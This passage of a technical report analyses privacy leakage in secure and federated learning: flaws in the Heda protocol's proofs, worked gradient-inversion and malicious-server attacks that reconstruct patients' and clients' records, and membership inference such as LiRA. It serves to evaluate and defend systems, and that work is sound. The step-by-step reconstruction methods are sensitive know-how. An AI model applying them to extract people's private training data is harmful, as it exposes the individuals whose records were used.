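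The recovery is exact if the step uses a single record and that record violates the margin. If the record doesn't violate the margin, θ′ is 0.95θ, and the company learns only that y(θ·x̂) was at least 1. Early in training, nearly every record violates the margin because θ is at or near zero, which makes y(θ·x̂) close to 0. Later, records that meet the margin stop contributing to the updates.

Heda also rounds, keeping two decimal places for every number, and this blurs the result.

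| | First measurement | Second measurement | Appended 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.95θ | 0.19 | 0.095 | 0.285 |
| Exact θ′ | 0.225 | 0.115 | 0.335 |
| Recovered from exact θ′ | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Rounded θ′ | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Recovered from rounded θ′ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Rounding shifts each parameter by at most 0.005, so dividing by 0.05 gives an error of at most 0.1 per feature, which this example reaches. Heda scales all features to lie between 0 and 1, so the company still gets a usable approximation of the patient's data. It also can't mistake the label, since 1.1 is far from −1. A smaller step size would protect the patient better. With λα = 0.01, the error could reach 0.5, half the range of a feature.

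But the company can narrow the range when training uses the same record again. The rounded value above puts the first measurement between 0.7 and 0.9. Suppose the first parameter is 0.31 when training next uses this patient's record. The exact new value is 0.3295, which rounds to 0.33 and puts the measurement between 0.61 and 0.81. Together, the two steps narrow the range to between 0.7 and 0.81. The company knows that both steps used the same patient's record because in Heda it picks the records.

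The number of patients this exposes depends on how long training runs. If each step draws one of the 699 records at random, 1,000 steps would use the records of about 530 different patients. On the paper's largest dataset, which has 32,561 records, 1,000 steps would use at most about 3% of them.

### Batches that the company has chosen

Zhu and colleagues write the update for one record, but they also describe the company as picking "a small number of records" at each step. For such a batch, the update contains the sum of the records that violate the margin, each multiplied by its label. Several sums with overlapping records can determine the individual records, though a single sum doesn't.

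For example, three ill patients might have first measurements of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5, and all violate the margin. The company gets 0.9 from a batch with the first two patients, 0.7 from a batch with the last two, and 1.2 from a batch with the first and third. It can then add 0.9 and 1.2, subtract 0.7 and halve the result to get 0.7, the first patient's measurement.

In general, for each feature, the company gets one equation per step and has one unknown per patient, so 1,000 steps could give enough equations to solve for 699 patients. The company also needs to know which records in a batch violated the margin, and Heda reveals this. The equations still have to be different enough from one another, and a patient whose record rarely violates the margin appears in few of them.

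Rounding hinders the company more here than it did with single records. If the program averages over a batch of 20, the rounding error in the batch's total can reach 2, while each patient's measurement is at most 1. The company would need many more steps to average out that error, and with large batches and coarse rounding it may never succeed. But the clinics would be relying on a side effect of the number format, which no proof covers.

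Using the whole dataset at every step prevents the company from choosing the batch, but a patient's record can still leak. If exactly one patient stops violating the margin from one step to the next, the sums for those steps differ by that patient's record.

### Logistic regression and naive Bayes

In logistic regression, the model outputs a probability p that the patient is ill, and y is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if healthy. The update for one record adds λ(y − p)x to θ. Features are never negative in Heda, so a rise in the parameters means the patient is ill and a fall means the patient is healthy. Zhu and colleagues print the update with a minus sign, which would push the model away from the right answer, but the leak is the same either way.

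The update gives the measurements only up to the factor y − p, but p is computed from θ and x, so the company can solve for it. With θ = (0.20, 0.10) and the ill patient from before, p is 0.545 and the update divided by λ is about (0.319, 0.182). Two records would produce this update. One is (0.7, 0.4), and the other has measurements of roughly 15 and 8.5, which can't occur when features lie between 0 and 1. The company therefore finds the right record again, up to rounding.

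For naive Bayes, the company computes probabilities directly from totals instead of training step by step. These totals include the number of ill patients with a certain attribute, the sum of a measurement over all patients and the sum of its squares. Zhu and colleagues claim perfect secrecy for these totals as well. If there were only two patients, a sum of 1.1 and a sum of squares of 0.65 would reveal their measurements, because only 0.7 and 0.4 fit. Over hundreds of patients, the totals reveal little about any one of them, so naive Bayes is the least exposed of the three models. The claimed equation is still false, because knowing the totals changes the probabilities of the possible patient data.

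### The simulator that ignores the output

Heda uses the usual simulation definition, so its proof needs a simulator for the company's view. For the SVM, Zhu and colleagues' simulator encrypts random numbers in place of the clinics' ciphertexts, which is fine because the company can't decrypt either set. The simulator picks a random θ for the update and a random 0 or 1 for the margin test. Zhu and colleagues then assert, citing perfect secrecy, that these values have the same distribution as the real ones.

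This claim is easy to test because a distinguisher may know the input records. For the patient above, it computes that the real θ′ is (0.23, 0.12, 0.34) after rounding and checks whether the view contains those numbers. A simulator that draws each parameter from the 201 two-decimal values between −1 and 1 will match all three about once in eight million tries, so the distinguisher is almost never wrong.

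The simulator could have done better, since the definition gives it the company's output, but defining that output is still a problem. Zhu and colleagues describe Heda's goal as letting a company learn "nothing but a final model". If the output is only the final θ, the simulator can copy it but can't determine the values in between, as the two pairs of patients in the previous section showed. So for a company that sees every step, the theorem with this output is false, whichever simulator is used.

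Changing the specification does fix it. The company's output becomes the whole list θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_T, where T is the number of steps, and the clinics get no output. The theorem is then that a semi-honest company learns nothing from SVM training beyond its own input and this list, if the Paillier encryption scheme that Heda uses is semantically secure and Heda's smaller protocols are secure.

At each step, the simulator for this theorem copies the old and new θ from the list. It works out the result of the margin test by checking whether the new θ is the old one shrunk by the known factor. It replaces the encrypted records, and everything the company computed from them, with encryptions of random numbers under the clinics' public keys. The company holds none of the private keys, so it can't distinguish these ciphertexts from real ones. The rest of the simulated view is identical to the real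 one.

The proof is now sound, but the patient is as exposed as before. The company can recover (0.7, 0.4, 1) from the simulated view by subtracting 0.95θ from θ′ and dividing by 0.05.

Zhu and colleagues partly acknowledge this elsewhere in the paper. They assume in their threat model that every owner has agreed to release the model to the company, and they explicitly exclude leakage from the parameters. They describe protection against such leakage as a separate problem whose solutions can be added to Heda, and they suggest differential privacy. Read this way, Heda hides the records during the computation without guaranteeing anything about θ, which is a reasonable scope. But they claim much more in their perfect-secrecy argument and in their stated goal that the company "cannot learn any sensitive information" in the dataset. A clinic that agrees to release the model may also not realise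 that this includes a thousand intermediate versions.

Zhu and colleagues argue against the suggested remedy of adding noise when training takes many steps, because it reduces accuracy. On the 699 records, Heda's naive Bayes model reached 95.27% accuracy, while a competing system that adds noise for differential privacy reached 72.09%.

### How related systems argue

I looked for the ciphertext argument in other systems of this kind and found better and worse versions of it.

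Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe *Pencil*, a system in which a company trains neural networks with several data owners, one per step, and receives each update in the clear. Their security definition lists "a series of weight updates" among the company's outputs and gives them to the simulator, so Pencil is a working example of the repaired theorem. They also note that the updates may leak training data, and they let the owner add random noise to each update before the company sees it. The noise is optional, and they left it out when comparing Pencil's accuracy with that of ordinary training.

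The definition has an error on the owner's side. During training, the owner sees the model's predictions for its own records, as the accompanying text allows. But the formula gives the owner's simulator only the records, and the simulator can't produce the predictions from those alone. Adding the predictions to its input fixes the definition.

A faster version of Pencil reuses a small set of random masks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the real and simulated views distinguishable. Instead of a simulation proof, they estimate that an attacker would have to try about 2²⁰⁰ values with their settings. This estimate applies only to brute-force search, so it doesn't rule out a more efficient attack.

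*A Study of Secure Algorithms for Vertical Federated Learning* (Wang and Wu, 2024) covers logistic regression between companies that hold different facts about the same people. Its abstract uses "secure" to mean that the whole process runs on encrypted data, and concludes that this resolves the privacy concern. Encryption addresses what the companies could learn from the messages, but whether they can learn anything else private depends on what each company decrypts.

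Hu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?*, examined that question for a group of open-source systems of this type. Party A holds the labels and some features, and party B holds other features of the same people. At each step, each party receives the gradient for its own parameters. Hu and colleagues ignored how the systems compute these gradients and asked what could be learned from the gradients alone.

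Party A's gradient is a sum over the batch of each person's features times a number that depends on the model's prediction and the label. A knows the features and who is in the batch, so only these multipliers are unknown. If the batch has no more people than A has features, the equations have a single solution, except in rare cases. Because the systems replace the logistic function with a straight line, each multiplier equals θ·x − 2y, where the label y is 1 or −1. A can remove its own share and the label term, leaving B's contribution to the prediction for each person. If B holds only one feature, A can then recover it.

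Party B can attack in the other direction. When training starts with θ close to zero, the multiplier is close to −2 for people labelled 1 and close to 2 for the others, so its sign reveals the label. These attacks need small batches but don't depend on any flaw in the encryption. Hu and colleagues conclude that systems relying on homomorphic encryption alone may carry severe privacy risks, and they propose adding noise before the parties exchange anything sensitive.

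*InstaHide* (2020) proposes a scheme that disguises each training image before anyone trains on it, and makes an argument that resembles Heda's but is logically sound. Training uses only the disguised images, so an attacker who has all of them can compute every intermediate θ. So θ can't reveal more about the original images than the disguised ones already do. But the disguised images did leak. Carlini and colleagues report that earlier attacks on InstaHide reconstructed the original images completely.

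This argument doesn't apply to Heda, because the company can't compute θ from the clinics' ciphertexts on its own. It needs the clinics to decrypt intermediate results. If it could compute θ alone, the encryption's semantic security would guarantee that θ reveals nothing about the records, and the model would be useless.

### Where Heda does have a ciphertext to attack

The clinics' encrypted records are ciphertexts in the ordinary sense, and for one of the two encryption schemes in Heda a ciphertext-only attack is a real danger. Logistic regression needs multiplication under encryption, which Paillier doesn't offer, so Zhu and colleagues use a variant of RSA called Cloud-RSA. To encrypt a number m, the clinic computes

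c = mᵉ mod N

where e is a fixed exponent and N is the product of two large primes. Nothing in this formula is random, so the scheme is deterministic, and equal numbers always give equal ciphertexts under the same key. Paillier avoids this by mixing a fresh random number into every ciphertext.

If a feature records whether a patient smokes, the company sees only two different ciphertexts in that column and can sort the patients into two groups. If it knows that about a fifth of the patients smoke, the smaller group is probably the smokers. This is still a ciphertext-only attack, because the attacker in such an attack is allowed to know how common each message is.

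If the company knows e, it can also encrypt every value a feature might take and compare the results with what the clinic sent. Zhu and colleagues list e among the clinic's private values, but the company needs it when Heda converts a Cloud-RSA ciphertext into a Paillier one, because it has to encrypt a random number of its own under the clinic's Cloud-RSA key. Features lie between 0 and 1 with two decimals, so there are only 101 possible values. The clinic encrypts the exponential of each feature, cut to two decimals and multiplied by 100, so that 0.1 becomes 110 and 0.2 becomes 122, but this doesn't add any possibilities. The company can compute all 101 encryptions in seconds and use them as a table to decode every feature of every patient at that clinic.

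Cloud-RSA is useful because multiplying two ciphertexts gives the ciphertext of the product, but this also lets the company check how the hidden numbers relate, even without e. For example, features of 0, 0.19 and 0.37 are encoded as 100, 120 and 144. Since 120 × 120 equals 100 × 144, the square of the middle ciphertext equals the product of the other two. Each such match narrows down the numbers the ciphertexts can stand for.

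Zhu and colleagues' proof for logistic regression assumes that Cloud-RSA is semantically secure, but Cloud-RSA is deterministic, so it isn't. Two patients with the same value get identical ciphertexts in the real view, whereas the simulator encrypts unrelated random numbers and produces different ones. Random padding would hide the repetition, but as Zhu and colleagues note, the usual padding for RSA destroys the multiplicative property that Heda needs. The repaired theorem therefore holds for the SVM protocol, which uses only Paillier. For logistic regression, Heda would need a different encryption scheme.

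## Recovering records from neural network updates

The company in Heda could recover a patient's record from a support vector machine's update with a subtraction and a division. A neural network's first-layer gradient also often contains the record intact, even though the network puts each record through several layers of arithmetic and its full gradient may have millions of entries. Anyone who sees the updates can exploit this, including the company in Heda and the server in federated learning.

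A fully connected layer is a row of neurons that each read the whole input. A neuron with weights w and a bias b computes

z = w·x + b

and outputs z if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. Programmers call this cut-off ReLU. A neuron is active for a record if that record gives it a positive z.

Let δ be the rate at which the training error changes with z. It depends on the label and on every later layer, but for one neuron and one record it is a single number. Raising the first weight by a tiny amount raises z by x₁ times that amount, and raising the bias raises z by the amount itself. The chain rule then gives

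gradient for the weights = δ·x

gradient for the bias = δ

Dividing the first by the second gives x.

Suppose δ is −0.2 for the ill patient from before, whose measurements are (0.7, 0.4). The neuron's weight gradient is (−0.14, −0.08) and its bias gradient is −0.2, so dividing the first by the second returns (0.7, 0.4). The division cancels δ, so the attacker doesn't need to know it or the label. If the attacker sees only the parameters before and after a gradient step, both gradients are multiplied by the learning rate, which also cancels. The bias plays the same part as the 1 that Heda appends to each record.

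The division works for every active neuron with a nonzero δ, so the update from a layer of 1,000 neurons may contain hundreds of copies of the same record. In a later layer, the division yields that layer's input, which is a processed version of the record. This matters for image models because most of them begin with convolutional layers, in which each neuron receives input from a small patch of the picture.

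### Several records in one batch

With a batch, each gradient adds up the contributions of all records that activate the neuron. The division then gives

λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + …, where λᵢ = δᵢ / (δ₁ + δ₂ + …)

The λs add up to 1, but some can be negative. If the batch also contains a patient with measurements (0.2, 0.9) and a δ of 0.1, the weight gradients add up to (−0.12, 0.01) and the bias gradients to −0.1. Their ratio is (1.2, −0.1), which is twice the first patient's measurements minus the second's and matches neither patient.

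Such mixtures still help an attacker. Bouros and Liavas (2026) point out in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* that the ratios from all neurons lie on the straight line through the two patients. With eight records, they lie in a flat region of seven dimensions. An attacker who knows this region has to find only seven numbers per picture, instead of the 150,528 that make up a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

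ReLU helps the attacker more because a neuron may activate for only one record in the batch. Dividing that neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient then gives exactly that record. Earlier attacks recovered only these isolated records. They missed any record that lies in the middle of the others, because each neuron divides the space of possible records along a flat boundary, and such a record can never be alone on one side.

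*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes a way around this limit. Once the server has one record, it can run that record through its own copy of the model, compute what the record added to the gradient, and subtract it. Suppose neuron A is active for patient 1, neuron B for patients 1 and 2, and neuron C for patients 2 and 3. A's ratio is patient 1's record. After the server subtracts patient 1's share from B's gradients, B's ratio is patient 2's record, and after it subtracts patient 2's share from C's gradients, C's ratio is patient 3's record. Some erasure-correcting codes, which restore data lost in transmission, use the same procedure, called peeling.

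The server must know which ratios are real records, because subtracting a mixture would spoil all the later steps. It also needs each record's label to compute the record's share. To find both, the server tries every possible label for a candidate record, computes the δ that the model would produce, and compares it with the observed bias gradient. A match with one label shows that the candidate is a real record with that label, since a mixture matches none.

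Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested a small network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. The weights were random, the client took one gradient step on a single batch, and the server only observed. The table gives the average share of records that the server recovered exactly, along with their labels.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
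| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| HARUS (smartphone motion sensors) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Recovery drops sharply beyond a certain batch size because peeling stops once every remaining neuron is activated by at least two unknown records. In one run with 256 records, the server recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 in successive passes before stopping at 61 in total. It recovered unusual records first because they activate neurons that rarely respond to anything else. Among clinic patients, those with unusual measurements would probably be exposed first.

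The ImageNet figures, though the most striking, are the least relevant to deployed systems, because hardly anyone classifies photographs with a network that starts with a fully connected layer. Such networks are common for tables of numbers, so the sensor data is the closest of the five datasets to the clinics' records.

### Guessing until the gradients match

If the first layer isn't fully connected, or peeling gets stuck, an attacker can search for the records instead. The attacker knows the model and can compute the gradient that any guessed record would produce. The search starts from random numbers, compares the guess's gradient with the observed one, and shifts the guess slightly in whichever direction brings the two closer. It repeats this thousands of times. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to suit the data, whereas here the parameters stay fixed and the data changes. In symbols,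 the attacker looks for the x that minimises

d(∇L(x, y), g) + λR(x)

Here g is the observed gradient, ∇L(x, y) is the gradient of the guess, and d measures the distance between them. R penalizes implausible guesses, with weight λ. Attackers can usually read the label y from the gradient of the last layer.

The linear regression at the start of this report trained on an ill patient with measurements (0.6, 0.8), which produced the gradient (−0.18, −0.24). A search for that patient might pass through these guesses:

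| Guess | Its gradient | Squared distance from the observed gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.25, −0.25) | 0.0050 |
| (0.6, 0.7) | (−0.21, −0.245) | 0.0009 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.18, −0.24) | 0 |

A search that starts at (0.2, 0.3) would probably end at about (0.26, 0.34) instead, the wrong candidate from the first section, which has the same gradient as the true record. For pictures, many different guesses may match the gradient almost equally well, and the penalty R helps choose among them.

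Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han introduced the method in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), using small, simple networks. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues attacked deeper networks by comparing only the directions of the gradients and penalising large differences between neighbouring pixels, since most photographs are smooth. Huang, Gupta and colleagues found in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) that some of the attacks relied on strong assumptions and were much weaker without them.

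Some attacks use more than the gradient. Many image models use batch normalisation, which rescales values by their average over the batch, and clients may send running averages along with their updates. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) shows that the server can calculate the batch's average from these running averages. By default, the new running average is nine tenths of the old one plus one tenth of the batch's average. If the old value was 2.0 and the new one is 2.1, the batch's average was 10 × 2.1 − 9 × 2.0 = 3. This result is exact after a single training step, and the attacker's guess at the batch must then match this average as well as the gradient.

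Newer attacks replace simple penalties with a model that has learned what plausible pictures look like. *GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. The server collects public pictures similar to the client's, computes updates from them and reconstructs the pictures from those updates. It trains the diffusion model on pairs of these poor reconstructions and their originals, then uses it to clean up its reconstructions of the client's pictures. The method raised similarity to the originals by up to 46% on a measure meant to reflect human judgement. In one example, the client had computed its update from 256 pictures of 224 by 224 pixels.

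A model of plausible pictures can fill in details that were never in the gradient. In *SoK* (security researchers' abbreviation for a systematic review), Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) attacked updates from pictures of clocks. The reconstructions had the right outline but lost the time, and reconstructions of other pictures lost text and numbers. Carletti and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that a reconstruction corresponds to the client's data. A convincing X-ray that matches no patient's reveals nobody's data, and the server has no original to check it against.

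### Text

Words, unlike pixels, can't change in tiny steps, so an attacker who gradually improves a guess ends up with numbers that correspond to no word and has to map them to actual words. *TIGER* (2026) adds that the number of possible texts grows with the vocabulary, the length of the text and the batch size, so direct searches often work poorly on large language models.

But attackers can also exploit features of language models that image models lack. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. In many models, a training step changes only the embeddings of words in the batch, so an attacker can tell from the update which words the batch contained. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) describes freezing the embeddings as a lightweight defence against this.

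An attacker can also use the flat regions described earlier to recover words, because a vocabulary is finite and each word can be tested against the region that the gradient defines. Words that don't fit are discarded. According to Bouros and Liavas, an attack called DAGER applies this method to language models, and *TIGER* combines several layers, which makes the attack less sensitive to noise.

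In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) treat the gradient as a sum of contributions from a few texts and search for the combination that explains it. They tested several model families and five languages. With batches of 16 long texts, they recovered the texts much more faithfully than earlier attacks did, and with batches of 128 they still recovered meaningful passages. In 2024, Du and colleagues judged the threat to language models to be limited, but that assessment now looks dated.

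### When the attacker chooses the model

A demander who only observes has to work with whatever model the protocol produces. In many systems, though, the server supplies the model, and a dishonest server can choose weights that make records easier to separate. In outline, it sets the first layer so that each neuron responds to few records, then divides as before.

With such weights, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered more than 90% of the records on many datasets at batch sizes of several hundred. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on tables of numbers, which many people considered safer than images. False rows are harder to spot than garbled images because they look much like real ones. The attacking server shifts the neurons' boundaries from round to round and uses an algebraic test to determine when it has isolated a record.

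One test of this attack used a client with 2,048 records from a US income survey. The client took a single gradient step per round, using all of its records. The network was fully connected, and the server knew only the range of each feature. The server recovered all 2,048 records in 11 rounds, with no false ones. An earlier attack had found nearly 1,000 true records after four rounds, but they were mixed with about 430 false ones that the attacker couldn't tell apart from the true ones.

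Many earlier attacks of this kind inserted an extra layer at the front of the model, which a client might notice. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes only the weights. It uses a fully connected layer already present further back in the network, recovers that layer's inputs by division, and works backwards to the original record. This last step relies on natural data compressing well, so that a few numbers describe most of a picture or a recording. ARES scored up to seven times higher than earlier attacks on a standard measure of image quality.

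In an intermediate case, the server openly chooses the architecture. Many projects now adapt an existing model by low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so clients send far fewer numbers. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, found that attacks on such updates often returned pictures with jumbled patches, because different arrangements gave nearly the same gradient. They then had the server add trainable parameters that encode each patch's position. This improved reconstructions of small photographs by 10.14 decibels, which means the squared error per pixel fell to about a tenth. In the main tests, the client trained on one picture for one step, and the attacker had a picture generator trained on similar data. Badiya and colleagues call this server honest but curious, since it follows the protocol and the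 added parameters also make the model slightly better. But standard models of this type don't have these parameters, so the result applies to a demander who both designs the model and observes the updates.

Simulation proofs offer little protection against such a server. If the specification lets the company supply the starting weights, they are its input, and it can choose crafted ones even when the protocol is proven secure against cheating parties. Data owners could instead draw the starting weights jointly at random. In later rounds, they would also have to check that the model they receive is the result of the previous round.

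Du and colleagues consider dishonest servers unrealistic because clients could easily detect the tampering. That is a fair objection to inserted layers and to weights that are mostly zero. It is weaker against Diana and colleagues' attack, which does not change the architecture and can use realistic-looking weights. The objection also assumes that someone on the client's side inspects the model.

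### When the server sees only a sum

Secure aggregation has much the same effect against an observing server as a larger batch. If several clinics each take one gradient step from the same θ on batches of equal size, the sum of their gradients is proportional to the gradient of the combined batch. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's figures for photographs then imply that a server would recover about 95% of the records from two clinics with 64 each, but only about 18% from four such clinics. The server also couldn't tell which clinic a record came from.

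Membership inference needs less information than reconstruction. An attacker who already has a person's record can compute the gradient it would produce and check whether the sum of the clients' updates points slightly in that direction. The other clients' contributions act as noise, but they point in many directions, so a small shift in each of a million parameters can add up to a clear signal. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi cite work by Ngo and colleagues (2024) showing that secure aggregation alone doesn't prevent membership inference, and say that designers therefore usually combine it with differential privacy.

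A dishonest server can also undo the mixing. Gong and colleagues describe an attack called LOKI, in which the server sends each client a differently configured model so that the clients' contributions end up in separate parts of the sum. The server then gets each client's share even though the aggregation protocol works as specified. Clients could notice this by comparing the models they received, if the protocol lets them. Gong and colleagues report that ARES also remains effective when clients use secure aggregation. *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024) reviews attacks by malicious servers and clients and describes how they break existing defences.

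### The case that the threat is overstated

Most of these experiments favour the attacker, and several reviews argue that real systems are much harder to attack. Du and colleagues make the most detailed case, based on tests of image attacks by a server that observes without interfering. Their first objection is that federated clients usually take many steps between reports, so the server sees the sum of many gradients, each computed at a slightly different θ. An attacker who treats this sum as one gradient reconstructs the wrong data.

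One study measured how extra local training steps affect image reconstruction, using a score of how different two pictures look and counting anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. The standard attack on four small photographs scored 0.019 after one local step, 0.12 after two, 0.15 after four and 0.25 after eight. By four steps, the reconstructions were unrecognisable for both attacks and both datasets tested. When clients divided their data into small batches, reconstruction also failed within ten steps, even if the server knew the clients' training settings. A client with thousands of records would take far more than ten steps.

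Du and colleagues' second objection is that different batches can produce the same gradient if the records in a batch contain more numbers than the model has parameters. ResNet-18, a common image model with about 11.7 million parameters, reaches that point with a batch of 78 pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. They found that attacks work well only on much smaller batches, with fewer than about 30 pictures of less than 64 by 64 pixels. They also found that attacks succeed only early in training, and that clients can block them with simple processing that many systems already use, such as rounding the updates to save bandwidth.

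Valadi and colleagues tested whether modern models leak training pictures. Several of them work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software, but their tests favoured the attacker. In the main tests, the client trained on one picture for one step, and the attacker knew the label and used a strengthened version of the attack. Of five modern models trained on ImageNet, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second picture to the batch reduced that to noise. Three object detectors leaked nothing under normal training.

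To test whether the attacks failed because the gradients held too little information or because the search was too weak, they moved step by step from random noise to the true picture. At each point they checked whether a step towards the true picture reduced the gradient mismatch more than each of ten random steps of the same size. For the detectors, at least one random step did better 88 to 97% of the time, so the mismatch gives a search almost no guidance towards the true picture. This is stronger evidence against recovery than a failed attack, because a better search might succeed where that attack failed.

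Small design choices made a large difference. ResNet-18, an older network, leaked when normalisation came before each convolution and resisted when it came after. Valadi and colleagues say their results don't cover the small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging, which resemble the models they found vulnerable. They also excluded learned models of plausible pictures and tried only one target per setting. They report that two other 2025 reviews, *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* and Carletti, Foggia and colleagues' *SoK*, also conclude that realistic settings constrain the attacks far more than early demonstrations suggested. The *SoK* is by the same group that built GUIDE.

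Newer attacks answer some of these objections, but usually only one or two at a time.

| Objection | Newer result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Large batches defeat attacks | Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recover 94.7% of 128 photographs; Li and Li recover meaningful text from batches of 128 | The photographs need a fully connected first layer and random weights |
| Several local steps defeat attacks | Badiya and colleagues report that their gains persist over several steps | Small batches only; the server prescribes the extra parameters |
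| Attacks work only early in training | Badiya and colleagues attack a model pre-trained on ImageNet | They attack it while clients adapt it to new data, not late in a long training run |
| Modern architectures resist | Badiya and colleagues attack a vision transformer; Gong and colleagues attack convolutional networks without changing their structure | The first needs added parameters, the second crafted weights |
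| Rounding or thinning out the updates is enough | Gong and colleagues report that ARES still works | Needs a dishonest server |

Newer work has done the least to answer the objection about local steps. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave it to future research, along with convolutional first layers. This objection also depends more than the others on how a system divides the work. In Pencil, and in any other system where the company sees every update, there are no extra local steps to protect the records.

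Such a company's data owners are still at risk even though attacks have been found to work only early in training, because the company sees the early steps too. A record recovered in the first round stays exposed even if attacks on later rounds fail.

In a Swedish pilot project, two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. As Valadi and colleagues recount, the Swedish privacy regulator concluded in 2023 that the local weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could potentially, though not easily, reconstruct. The project was not extended. Valadi and colleagues present this as a warning against abandoning useful projects because of a poor understanding of the risk, but they studied images and leave open whether their findings apply to tables of patient data. On tabular data, Shariati and Alambardar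 Meybodi's observing server recovered every record in a batch of 64 after a single training step, and Diana and colleagues' dishonest server recovered 2,048. If the Swedish providers trained for many local steps between exchanges, neither figure would apply directly.

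## What a finished model, or two versions of it, reveals

If the company receives only the final θ, as in SecureML, it can no longer subtract one training step from the next. But training fits θ to the patients' records, so the finished model usually does slightly better on those records than on similar ones from elsewhere, and an attacker can look for that difference.

### Testing whether one patient took part

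The simplest membership inference attack computes the model's loss on a person's record (the error that training tries to reduce) and guesses that the record was a member of the training set if the loss is low. Carlini, Chien and colleagues tested this on a picture classifier in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021). The guess was right 60% of the time, against 50% for random guessing. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, only 48% were members, because a low loss often means only that a picture is easy to classify.

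Their own attack, LiRA (for "likelihood ratio attack"), allows for this by asking how other models do on the same record. To test one patient, the company would gather records of similar people and train a few hundred comparison models, half of them on data that include the patient and half on data that don't. Each model assigns some probability p to the patient's true diagnosis. The company converts p to φ = log(p/(1 − p)), because these values roughly follow a normal distribution, and works out the mean μ and variance σ² for each half. Then it computes φ for the real model and forms the ratio

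Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

Here N(φ; μ, σ²) is the height of the normal curve at φ, and "in" and "out" stand for the models trained with and without the patient.

Suppose the two means are 3 and 1, both standard deviations are 1, and the real model gives the true diagnosis a probability of 0.95. Then φ is 2.94 and Λ is about 6.6, so this result is about 6.6 times as likely if the patient was in the training set. If the company first put the chance of membership at 50%, it should now be 87% sure that the patient was a member, but if it started at 1%, it should be only about 6% sure.

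By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on the likelihood ratio gives the highest possible detection rate at any given rate of false alarms. This guarantee holds for the ratio computed from the entire model, but nobody can calculate that ratio. LiRA reduces each model to one number, so a better attack may exist.

### Why the false alarms matter

An attack that identifies 0.1% of patients with certainty and guesses blindly about the rest has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about every patient, but the second exposes practically nobody. Carlini and colleagues therefore fix a low false-positive rate, the share of non-members whom the attacker wrongly labels as members, and report the share of members the attacker correctly identifies. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the simple loss attack identified no members.

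At the same rate, Carlini and colleagues used LiRA to identify 8.4% of the members on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, 27.6% on CIFAR-100, which has more categories, and 1.4% on a small language model. They used 256 comparison models for each.

Those picture classifiers had fitted their training data very closely. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) repeated the test on models that practitioners would be more likely to deploy. They varied the training pictures more, switched off random neurons during training and penalised large weights. In a further test, they started from a network already trained on ImageNet photographs. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10.

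| Training method | Accuracy on new pictures | Loss on new pictures relative to training pictures | Members caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 93.6% | 71 times | 10.3% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 times | 2.7% |
| The same, starting from a pre-trained network | 97.0% | 1.4 times | 0.5% |

On CIFAR-100, the share fell from 15.8% to 3.1% and then 2.4%. On a table of shopping records, the measures against overfitting reduced the share from 4.5% to 0.8%, but also lowered accuracy by almost two percentage points.

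Earlier tests set the threshold for an accusation using the attacked model's own training data, which a real attacker doesn't have. Jebreel and Sánchez instead had the attacker set it using the comparison models, aiming for almost no false alarms. Against the better-trained CIFAR-10 model, 91% of accusations were right on average if a tenth of the candidates were members, and 67% if only one in a hundred was. Repeated runs flagged quite different sets of records, so one run doesn't show which patients are exposed.

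These numbers are reassuring for clinics whose model demander trains carefully, but the clinics don't choose the training method in a system like Heda. Even at a rate of 0.5%, the attacker identifies about one member in 200.

Image generators also leak information about their training data. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that four earlier attacks identified 2.8% to 8.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images at a 1% false positive rate, and that a new attack outperformed all four. All the attacks were weaker on models trained for a shorter time.

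### Language models

LiRA takes a lot of computation to run on language models because the attacker has to train so many of them. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters each, for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

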